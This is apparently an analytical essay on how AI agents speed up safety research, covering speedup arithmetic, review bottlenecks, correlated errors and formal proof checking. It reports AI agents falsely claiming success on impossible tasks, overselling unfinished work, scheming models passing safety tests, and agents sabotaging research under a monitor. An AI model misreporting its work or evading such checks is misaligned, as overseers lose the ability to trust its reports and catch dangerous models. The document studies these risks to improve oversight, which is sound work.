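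### A two-hour simulation

METR also wanted to know how its work would change with much better agents. In the tabletop exercise that Kwa ran, one manager and two researchers played themselves for two hours. They kept their real priorities but imagined having agents with a time horizon of 200 hours, compared with about 12 hours for the best models in February 2026. On well-defined tasks, the agents' horizon at 80% success would be 40 hours. The agents would write as well as a new METR employee, given the right background information. In the scenario, everyone outside METR still had February 2026 technology.

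Each turn covered half a working day and took 15 minutes. The players spent five minutes on a team meeting and ten simulating five hours of work. The players filled in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each hour. Kwa, as game master, decided how well the agents did on tasks without a clear test of success. The group played four turns, which simulated two working days.

Most participants estimated that they had worked three to five times as fast as they would have with the real agents of the time, or that they had done one to two weeks' work in two days. Kwa used the lower figure to work out a rough relation between the total speedup and the time horizon, $TH$. The imagined horizon was about 17 times as long as the real one, and $17^{0.39}$ is about 3, so

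$$\text{speedup} \propto TH^{\,0.39}$$

If this is right, doubling the time horizon makes a team only about 1.3 times as fast, and a tenfold increase makes it about 2.5 times as fast. With the higher estimate of five, the exponent would be 0.57 and a tenfold increase would make the team 3.7 times as fast.

This was a simulation in which no agents did any work. The speedup came from people guessing what imaginary agents would achieve, with a game master who shared many of their assumptions, and Kwa himself warns that optimism may have inflated the figure. An exponent based on one such guess only summarises that guess and is not a sound basis for forecasts. What the players did during the exercise is more useful than the speedup figure.

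They no longer had time to develop an idea before somebody's agent had built it. They spent their time understanding results on easy tasks and checking the work on tasks near the limit of the agents' ability. Nate Rush used the first day to have agents improve METR's system for collecting data from people, but on the second day he was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Overnight, agents could do work that would take a human perhaps 200 hours, but only if somebody had a suitable task ready in the evening, such as improving a well-defined score.

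### A limit on the total speedup

However fast agents become, the work they don't do still takes time. Suppose a job takes one unit of time without AI, and AI speeds up a share $p$ of it by a factor of $s$. That share now takes $p/s$, and the rest still takes $1-p$. The job as a whole is therefore faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, also applies to agents. If agents do 80% of a job 20 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the total speedup is $1/(0.2 + 0.04)$, or about 4.2. If they did their share instantly, the speedup would still be only 5.

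| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 20 |

A team whose agents do 80% of a job five times as fast could make the agents four times faster still, or have them do 95% of the job at their current speed. Either change would make the whole job about 4.2 times as fast as it was without agents. Once agents are fast, finding more work they can do is usually a better use of effort than speeding them up further.

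In the hypothetical comparison of AI incident laws, agents cut the research on individual countries from 120 hours to 26 but don't shorten the other 17 hours of work. This makes the whole project 3.2 times as fast. Even perfect agents whose work needed no checking could make it only about eight times as fast.

The formula applies to a job that doesn't change, so it gives the uplift on old tasks. If half the work is done twice as fast, the gain is 33%, the same as for METR's engineer who still produces four documents and four program changes. People who can change the mix of their work may gain more. If country research suddenly took much less work, an institute might cover 60 countries and write a shorter report, though its final comparison would need more thought.

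### Forty-two days for eight hours of agent work

Kwa also imagined a future METR project to publish a study of whether AI agents can sabotage research together while a monitor watches them. The project takes about 42 days, or roughly 1,000 hours, from first idea to publication. Agents work for about eight of those hours, not counting time spent running the tests.

An agent builds the test software in three hours, a job that would have taken a person more than two weeks in 2024. The rest of the project is mostly waiting. METR takes ten days to get access to an unreleased model and fine-tunes some public models over the same ten days. Its leaders spend five days reviewing the draft. The company that made the unreleased model takes 14 days to check the findings before publication, and another internal review takes three days.

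The agents greatly shortened the project, which would have taken at least 56 days without them, but making them faster would save little more time. If they had needed no time at all, the project would have finished eight hours sooner, a gain of less than 1%. If the company had reviewed the findings in four days instead of 14, the project would have taken 32 days and been 1.3 times as fast.

A nonprofit in this position should look for delays in its schedule before it buys more agents. It could reduce them without better AI by agreeing on a review deadline with the company in advance, applying for access to the model before the test software exists, or asking its leaders to comment on the design so that they find less to change at the end.

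Other existential-risk work has even longer waits. A laboratory can't make cells grow much faster, and a parliamentary committee may meet once a month. Agents can prepare ten versions of an amendment overnight, but the committee won't consider the amendment until its next meeting.

### Several projects at once

People can use the waiting time by running several projects in parallel. In Kwa's example, the researcher's own main steps take about nine days: two to design the study, three to repair broken tasks, two to read what the models did and two to write it up. Each project would still take six weeks, but she could publish three or four papers in that time instead of one.

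One researcher can run only so many projects, because she has to remember where each one stands, even if agents brief her, and the same managers have to review them all. Kwa expects that people will stop adding projects when another would mean too much switching between tasks, and will then put the extra effort into improving each one slightly. He also expects prioritising to become harder. When agents can carry out an idea almost as fast as someone can describe it, trying the best three ideas at once may be better than choosing among them, but three half-finished studies are much harder to manage than one.

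Researchers can also loosen the limit by acting on a guess before the answer arrives. For example, they could start a ten-day experiment before they know whether the project will need it. If there is a 40% chance that it will, they save four days on average and waste the computing power six times out of ten. That is a good trade for a group with a deadline and plenty of money, but not for most nonprofits.

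Tom Cunningham, one of the players, suggested having agents predict feedback. Every draft would come with an agent's best guess at what particular colleagues would object to, how a planned survey would turn out and how readers on social media would react. The author could click on each guess to see the reasons for it. Suppose a manager takes five days to comment on a draft, and a draft normally needs three rounds of comments. If the predicted comments let the author fix the obvious problems first, so that one round is enough, the author saves ten days of waiting.

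An agent's predictions can't replace real responses. Its prediction of a survey's result is not evidence of what people think, though it can reveal a badly worded question before anyone has to answer it. Predicted comments could also do harm if a researcher drops an unusual idea because an agent expects her manager to dislike it. Cunningham planned to improve a draft until real feedback would tell him as much as possible, and then send it out.

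Agents can also make their work quicker to check. Kwa thinks that as long as agents make mistakes, their most valuable output may be evidence that their work does what the person asked for. This evidence might be tests, or a list showing where the program implements each line of the design. In the formula, quicker checking reduces the share of the job that AI leaves untouched.

### What AI companies gained in 2026

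Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) asked how much more research this implied. If a researcher used to spend half her time coding, and every result needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code she produced. An eightfold increase therefore means that contributors now produce more code relative to their other work, unless much of the code is padding.

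Kwa therefore uses a standard economic formula in which people can partly replace one kind of work with another. If $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that went into coding before AI, the researcher's uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

If AI helps less with the most important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. It falls to about 2 if AI also writes nearly twice as many lines as a person would for the same purpose. Kwa settles on about 2.5, but other METR staff disagree with his assumptions. He leaves out AI's help outside coding, so the true figure could be higher.

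Even a correct figure for researchers' productivity gain would overstate how much faster the company progresses, because AI development also needs computing power. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of research grows roughly as labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. On that assumption, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.8 if computing power stays the same.

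In November, METR published an investigation of Anthropic based on 11 weeks with its internal data and staff. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to the company's own index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it is very unsure of that share, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still directed the work, and AI mostly assisted them.

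The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for the number of people surveyed, its framing and the precision of its questions.

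Greenblatt's formula allows a rough comparison of these numbers. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would require researchers to be about 2.7 times as productive as before, close to Kwa's estimate. If researchers were 12 times as productive, progress should have been almost four times as fast. The employees may well be telling the truth about particular tasks, but a company as a whole speeds up less than the tasks that speed up most.

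The public can't check much of METR's evidence, since Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this, arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, so the models may have improved less at other work.

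METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report as a sign that AI might soon build its own successors with little human help. Steps that must happen one after another may not prevent that. An AI developer under pressure can shorten its reviews and buy more computing power, while a nonprofit that depends on outside reviewers and regulators can't, so the same agents may speed up the developer more than the nonprofit.

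By contrast, Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress as of October, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In April, chief executive Sundar Pichai had described a complex code migration that went six times as fast as it would have a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The two reports are compatible. If such migrations made up 5% of the company's work, doing them six times as fast would speed up the whole by only about 4%.

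Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times at the end of November that AI's help in building better AI was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he also credited investments made six or seven months earlier and saw no sudden change. His comments may mean that AI's contribution grew during the autumn, since the interview also covered models newer than Argon. But he gave no measurements, and an executive's explanation of a success to a newspaper is weaker evidence than a formal report that found no speed-up.

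### More code, and a longer queue

When agents speed up one step of a job and people still do the next, the amount of finished work may not rise significantly. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who analysed records from more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. After a company introduced coding agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. But the companies didn't complete significantly more tasks or product features, and the tasks hadn't become larger or more complex.

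The extra work was held up in review. The average change took 49% longer to get into the program after submission, and reviewers asked for corrections almost twice as often. There were 23% more changes and 35% more comments on each, or about 66% more comments in total, while the share of employees who review code rose by only 14%. AI wrote fewer than a quarter of the comments. These are averages up to March 2026, so companies with newer models or better habits may have done better.

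Security work has a similar queue. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The list marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to the software's maintainers, so about one in 23 had been fixed. Cotra wants agents to find and patch holes in critical systems before attackers find them, but a patch only protects users once a maintainer has accepted it and they have installed it.

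A biosecurity group could easily end up with more flagged cases than its staff can review. If its agents flag 1,000 suspicious DNA orders a week and its staff can investigate 50, an agent that flags 2,000 only lengthens the list. An agent that ranks the orders by danger, or collects the customer's published work before a person opens the file, could help a great deal.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect automated research to increase the need for oversight because it produces more experiments, code and decisions to review. They recommend recording how researchers divide their time, which would reveal a growing review backlog before it stops the work. Reviewers in a hurry may also miss errors. The paper also recommends that companies compare safety teams' gains with those of other teams, since there is little data on this.

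### What happens to junior staff

During the exercise, Cunningham felt like the head of a research laboratory or a partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. He spent his time reviewing others' work, giving advice and waiting for the next version. Under the heading "Only the senior survive", he concluded that junior people, who know less about the subject, would struggle to contribute in such a world.

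The speedup formula supports the same conclusion. Junior researchers typically read papers, clean data, write code and prepare first drafts, which are the tasks agents speed up most. Senior staff usually decide what to study and whether to trust the result, so their time becomes the main constraint. A manager with money for one more salary may then prefer a second experienced reviewer to three assistants.

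There are signs of this in the software industry. Semafor reports that Snap, which makes Snapchat, cut its planned headcount in the same month that AI's share of its code reached 65%. It also reports that employment among younger software developers has fallen 20% since its peak in late 2022. Neither fact proves that AI was the cause. A hiring boom ended in late 2022, so some decline was likely anyway, and Snap may have had other reasons to save money.

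Junior staff also have some advantages. The developers whom AI slowed down in early 2025 had worked on their projects for years, and a newcomer who needs unfamiliar code explained may gain more from an agent than they did. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains in value. The average respondent had programmed for 12 years but had used AI for programming for only 19 months, so a recent graduate can match their AI experience fairly quickly. No trial has compared what junior and senior people in existential-risk work gain from agents.

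The effect on training may be more serious than the effect on this year's jobs. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing the work themselves could lose the detailed understanding they need to notice errors. A young analyst who never reads the 400 papers on DNA screening may never learn which laboratories exaggerate. If an organisation loses 10% of its senior people each year and trains no replacements, fewer than half will be left after seven years. Somebody who expects AI to replace their judgement by then might accept that, but relying on this is risky because the field's work depends on people being able to judge AI.

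An organisation can still give new analysts some of the training without losing the speed that agents provide. In the comparison of incident laws, somebody has to research three countries by hand to test the agents, which is a good job for a new analyst. She could then resolve differences between the agents' answers, with a senior colleague reviewing her first few decisions. This would take longer than having the senior colleague do it all, but the analyst would soon be able to run the next comparison herself.

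Juniors could also check agents' work. In his comparison with a laboratory, Cunningham says he thinks many heads of laboratories are too busy to follow detailed statistical arguments, so their students have little reason to check the arguments, and the laboratory may publish superficial papers. He worries less about this with agents because checking their work takes little effort. Where another agent can't do the checking, a junior researcher with time to read one argument properly may be more useful than a senior one with 20 reports to approve.

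## Errors that reviewers do not catch

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can approve work that is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., UK AI Security Institute) argues that AI agents could build a convincing but badly mistaken case that a new model is safe, even if none of them intends any harm. The paper is about alignment research, but much of its argument applies to any large body of work that nobody can test directly.

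One plan, much like Leike's, begins with an agent that researchers have confirmed isn't scheming. People and many copies of this agent study its more capable successor and combine their results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which then helps assess the next model. One wrong assessment can therefore make all the later ones unreliable. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of clearing a scheming model, a series of ten would have about a 40% chance of including at least one such mistake.

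Bowkis and colleagues concentrate on the case where everybody is honest and the research looks good, but people wrongly believe they have succeeded. The plan could also fail because a scheming agent sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next model safe, though in the latter case people would at least know they had failed.

### From fuzzy tasks to false confidence

Some alignment research tasks are crisp, such as proving a theorem, because experts agree on what counts as success. Others are fuzzy, meaning that they have no clear criteria of success. People can do some fuzzy tasks easily, such as telling whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. The problem is hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

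Errors in measuring alignment are hard for reviewers to catch because the work depends on judgement. Nobody can safely give a possibly misaligned AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and watch what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and then have to judge how much the results apply to the model they are worried about. Combining many such results into one estimate also takes judgement, as does deciding which lines of research deserve more resources. Even in a seemingly well-defined task, such as testing a model for bad behaviour, an agent has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario and how to interpret what the model did.

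If people misjudge these tasks in a consistent way, agents that learn from their ratings will make consistent mistakes. Human scientists have made such mistakes too. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, although they had no good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are fairly easy to test, whereas psychology has been worse at correcting itself. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error.

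This last step is convincing for a model that could do catastrophic harm, but less so for the weaker models before it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so researchers can still learn from their mistakes. The argument therefore depends on how much each model differs from the one before, because the lessons should mostly carry over if the differences are small.

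### Why agents' mistakes may be harder to see

Human research is also full of errors, but Bowkis and colleagues think agents' errors will be harder to find than people's, partly because training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones in a project, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 110 mistakes and miss 90. Now suppose training removes the kinds of mistake that reviewers caught, leaving 10 obvious and 80 subtle ones in the next project. The same reviewers catch 25 and miss 65. A manager who counts only the mistakes that reviewers catch would think the agent had become more than four times as reliable, but the number they miss has fallen by only about 28%.

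Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. For example, one might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name and realise it is being tested. A reviewer can easily fix this but may never think to look for it. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from details that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

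Later, agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts. Agents may also begin to invent the metrics that other agents try to score well on. A flaw in such a metric would affect all the research that relied on it. In Anthropic's experiments on alignment failures, people still chose the benchmarks.

Testing more ideas makes these problems worse, and not only because reviewers run short of time. Suppose a fleet of agents tests 100 ideas, 20 of them good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. She approves 18 good ideas and 4 bad ones. If cheap labour lets the fleet test 1,000 ideas but still only 20 are good, she approves 18 good ideas and 49 bad ones. Most of the ideas she approves are now bad, even though she is as careful as before. Goldhaber and Hoogland envision thousands of agents testing slight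 variations of an idea, which would require a much stricter test than a reviewer who accepts 5% of bad ideas.

Bowkis and colleagues support their claim with examples of false but persuasive mathematical proofs and of agents overselling unfinished work. People caught all of these errors, which is why the paper could cite them. The paper doesn't measure how many errors survive careful review in agents' research compared with people's, so this part of the argument is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding.

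### What ten votes are worth

Shared mistakes also make a vote among several agents worth much less. Suppose ten agents answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a country's law covers AI incidents, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{10-k} \approx 0.967$$

Another 2.6% of votes are ties. If a coin toss settles those, the vote is right 98% of the time.

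Now suppose all the errors have one cause. For instance, the ten agents might run on the same model, which might misunderstand a legal term that appears in one law out of five. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but they all get the same laws wrong. The vote is also right 80% of the time, so ten agents are no more accurate than one.

Real teams probably fall somewhere in between. In the middle row of the table, a shared mistake affects 10% of the questions, and each agent makes enough independent mistakes on the rest to bring its overall accuracy to 80%.

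| Errors of ten agents | Vote is right | Unanimous votes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 98% | Almost none |
| Shared on 10% of questions, otherwise independent | 90% | 27% |
| Completely shared | 80% | 20% |

In the mixed case, a thousand agents would still be right only 90% of the time. Their agreement is also misleading. More than a quarter of unanimous votes are wrong, compared with about one in 500 split votes, because a split means the shared mistake didn't occur. An analyst who reviews only the split votes would be checking the answers least likely to be wrong.

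In the comparison of incident laws, checking a random sample of the entries on which both agents agree is therefore essential. So is comparing the agents' entries with those the analysts researched by hand, provided at least one of the laws in the hand-researched countries contains the term that the model gets wrong.

### Sound papers and an unsound conclusion

Correlation between pieces of research can also mislead people, even when each piece is accurate. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by the same agent, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same wrong theory of why models behave as they do, they all lose their value.

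A simple model with invented numbers gives an idea of the size of the problem. Each paper reports one test. A model that isn't scheming always passes, and a scheming model passes half the time by luck. But if the shared theory is wrong, a scheming model passes every test. Let $\pi$ be the probability of scheming before any tests and $w$ the probability that the theory is wrong. After a model has passed $n$ tests, the probability that it is scheming is

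$$P = \frac{\pi q}{\pi q + 1 - \pi}, \qquad q = w + (1-w)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n}$$

If $\pi$ is 10% and the theory is certainly right, ten passes reduce the risk to about 1 in 9,000. If there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, the risk is 1 in 46, about 200 times as high. Another 90 papers based on the same theory would leave it at 1 in 46. One paper that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to 1 in 91, even if its test were no better than the others.

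Agents make shared assumptions more likely because they have the same weights, training data and training process. The people who review their work also have biases in common, as do research projects that use the same methods. Some of these connections are easy to see, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique, but others aren't visible in any pair of papers. For example, if you toss two coins, you can make three statements about the result: the first coin is heads, the second coin is heads, and the coins match. Any two of these statements are independent, but knowing whether two are true tells you whether the third is. Papers can likewise depend on one another as a group even when every pair is independent.

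A new model can invalidate many papers at once, without warning. For example, many papers might assume that a model can't influence its own training, and the next model might learn to do so.

A person can think carefully about five papers, so one could ask an agent to pick the few that matter most, but everything would then depend on the agent's choice. Engineers who argue for the safety of complex systems have proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilities, to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These may help with known connections, but they can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

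### Judging the work and how it came about

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which judges a piece of research by reading it, from process-focused evaluation, which examines how somebody produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can learn enough physics to check it, or look at the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most people mix the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this is good evidence only because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. The same detail and consistency would be weaker evidence from a superintelligence, which could invent one.

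Human review may work less well on agents than on colleagues. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. She has less evidence of that for an agent, so she has to rely more on the text. This difficulty is smaller for the agents Carlsmith wants, which would match the best human experts and not be superintelligences, because an equal's work is much easier to review than a superior's.

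People can learn about the process behind an agent's work in two main ways. The first is to study its behaviour. For example, they can train it on easy physics problems and check whether the training helps with harder ones. If it does, they have some reason to trust the agent on problems too hard for them to check. The second is to look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Both methods become much less reliable if the agent is deliberately misleading the people who use them.

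### Two remedies and their weaknesses

Bowkis and colleagues think that people can't simply train agents on human ratings of work that is hard to supervise, because the ratings are unreliable. Review would improve if agents had to point out their most important decisions and reviewers discussed their opinions in a structured way. Bowkis and colleagues consider these measures insufficient and look at two more ambitious remedies.

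Generalisation means training an agent on a task that people can judge and relying on the skill to carry over to one they can't. For example, researchers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal dishonest models might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But they can't confirm that the skill carries over unless they can judge the new experiments. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent has only learned to predict the results of bad tests.

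Models have become good at writing, which has no clear-cut right answers. Some people cite this as a reason to expect judgement to emerge if developers train models on more and more tasks that a computer can mark. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers could train models to write well directly, because people judge writing fairly reliably. The success at writing is therefore weak evidence about how models will do on tasks that people misjudge.

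Scalable oversight could break a difficult judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two agents, a person might have to settle only the one point on which the whole argument depends. But some of the parts will still need judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how far the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one. The method remains useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

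Putting the parts back together is also difficult. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every step is right. A safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no satisfactory method for doing this. More generally, Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of average online workers could judge new research in string theory, however well somebody divides the task and however many AI debates they hear. Human experts might be in the same position with research far beyond them.

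Researchers can test both remedies on questions with known answers. For example, someone without medical training could judge medical research with an agent's help, and a doctor could then mark the judgements. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing on research projects that finished after a model's training ended. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, which people would have time to read. A second agent would use the new papers to predict the conclusions of the original research. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new papers would score. This would shorten the reading, but a mistake that runs through the original research could survive, because repeating it in the new papers would raise their score.

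### Starting with what experiments can settle

To address the evaluation problem, Carlsmith proposes automating the research that is easier to judge and using it to help with the rest. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In the easiest fields, they check whether a number went up, such as a model's score at predicting text. In what he calls normal science, including most biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed and which predictions came true. That takes judgement, but scientists have a good record of agreeing. He considers humanity's record much weaker in conceptual research, where people can only weigh arguments.

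Research counts as conceptual in this sense only if nobody can test it before having to rely on it. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because astronomers could check its predictions. Much alignment research is normal science by this standard, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating that part. Agents could then run huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods and interpretability, which would make it easier to judge their conceptual work. For instance, they could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which review method finds the most.

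He is also somewhat reassured that other industries have the same problem. A company that wants AI to find a cure for cancer needs to know whether the AI's biology is sound, and it will pay for better ways to tell. But mistakes in most other fields do less harm than approving a dangerous AI would, and the solutions may arrive too late if developers automate AI research first.

This doesn't fully answer Bowkis and colleagues. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building AI researchers as good as the best humans won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't test. But he agrees that somebody must combine the evidence into an accurate assessment of the risk, which is partly conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes to do the most damage at that step. Carlsmith's order of work is still sensible, because experiments can at least show which review methods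 miss obvious errors. It would help most if the final assessment rested on a few strong experiments rather than thousands of weak ones.

The distinction also helps identify which existential-risk work is most exposed to errors that reviewers miss. Carlsmith worries more about evaluation in conceptual alignment research than in forecasting, cybersecurity and hardware for monitoring computing power. Macrostrategy is also largely conceptual, so it may be similarly exposed.

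### Mathematics, where a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that an unreleased model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that the company chose the results it considered significant.

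About 45% of the manuscripts came with some code in Lean, a programming language for proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A small program called the kernel checks every logical step of a Lean proof, much as an auditor can check that accounts add up without knowing the business.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction from that paper. None of the three had Lean code. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. But Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside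 experts with finding the error in the withdrawn papers.

The small share of three out of 722 includes only errors that somebody found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the manuscripts without Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised to see one error spread through several papers, and that OpenAI should have announced the verified ones first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

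A paper's Lean code may prove something other than what the paper says, so the code alone doesn't guarantee the result. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's finding that of 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but a reader who assumed so after seeing "checked in Lean" would have been wrong for about one in eight of these theorems.

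Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who writes the Xena blog, therefore asks four questions about any proof checked in Lean, which Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* lists:

- Is the statement the right one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude, and it is about 17 million lines long, more than anybody can read. One kernel checked it in 28 minutes. By comparison, twelve referees spent four years on a 1998 proof about the densest way to stack spheres and ended up 99% sure it was right.

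The Riemann proof also shows how to avoid shared errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that programmers have written Lean's kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. The kernels also follow strict logical rules, whereas Claude is a statistical model. Agreement among the kernels is therefore much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than agreement among ten copies of Claude.

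Formal proofs let mathematicians build on a result without relying on the reputation of its author or journal. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can check every result she uses, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. This is process-focused evaluation in Carlsmith's terms. Formalising a proof can add relatively little work. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and 17 more to formalise and verify the solution.

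People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they intend, but that is much less work than checking the proof themselves. The Riemann proof used a one-line definition that was already in Lean's public library, but nobody has a one-line definition of a model that isn't scheming. A perfect proof about a bad definition would be dangerous because it would give people false confidence. Existential-risk groups can use formal proofs for parts of their work, such as showing that security software meets its specification, but not for deciding whether a treaty is wise.

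Correct proofs can also be hard to use. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop, according to Infobae, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, but only one of those was formally verified. He expects acceptance to take time, even in a field where a computer can do much of the checking.

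### When models guess

Some errors are much simpler than a hidden assumption. A model that can't do a task can report that it can't or produce something plausible instead. Similarly, a model that lacks a fact can leave a blank or make up an answer. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, one of its earlier models, falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts at impossible coding tasks.

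A model that guesses a lot may also be able to answer more questions correctly, so it isn't necessarily wrong more often overall. But guessing matters a great deal to anyone deciding which answers to trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. Of the remaining 40, one guesses wrongly on 60% and the other on 5%, and both decline to answer the rest. The first gives 84 answers, of which 29% are wrong. The second gives 62, of which about 3% are wrong, and leaves the other 38 questions for a person to look up.

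For a literature review or a comparison of laws, a model that leaves an entry blank when it has no answer, even if it knows somewhat less, would usually be a better choice than one that invents an answer. A blank entry takes up 20 minutes of an analyst's time, while an invented one can end up in a report. If the specification allows "none found" as an answer, an agent has no reason to fill the gap, though it may still fail to recognise that there is one.

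### Estimating what reviewers miss

An organisation can roughly estimate how many errors its reviewers miss by planting some. Suppose someone hides 20 mistakes in a set of agents' reports and keeps a list. The reviewers find 15 of them, or 75%, along with 9 real mistakes. If real mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones, there were about 12 real mistakes and the reviewers missed about 3.

Planting errors in a report will underestimate how many errors reviewers miss if the real ones are harder to find, and errors that a person invents probably look like human mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues propose a tougher test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of research papers and another team tries to catch them with help from agents. The organisers would record which errors the second team missed and how serious they were. A small group could try this on one old report in an afternoon,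 before it relies on its reviewers to check a thousand new ones.

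## Agents that cheat, exceed their instructions or expose secrets

Most of the mistakes that reviewers miss are probably honest ones. But agents also cheat, use systems without permission, and sometimes do worse work than they could. They can also give away secrets. An organisation should treat these problems separately, because they do different kinds of damage and need different precautions.

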